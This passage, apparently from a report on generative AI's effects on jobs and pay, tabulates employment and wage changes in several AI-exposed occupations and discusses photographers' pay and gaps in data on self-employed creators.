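| US workers aged 22–25 in exposed jobs at ADP firms, November 2022–June 2026 | −11% | Base pay in line with less exposed jobs |
| **Neither** | | |
| 38 US occupations with high AI applicability, 2019–24 | +4% | Mean −1% |
| US technical writers, 2019–24 | +9% | Mean −2% |
| Danish chatbot users in 11 occupations, to December 2024 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect on the mean |

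The number of employed photographers has fallen about 5 percent since 2019, and their median pay, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 2 percent. Both changes are small enough to be sampling error.

Several of these groups have no published median, so the lack of a documented fall doesn't show that typical pay held up. This gap in the data is widest for illustrators, novelists and other mostly self-employed creators. British authors' median income fell much further than translators' pay, but the evidence comes from surveys of authors and mostly predates generative AI.
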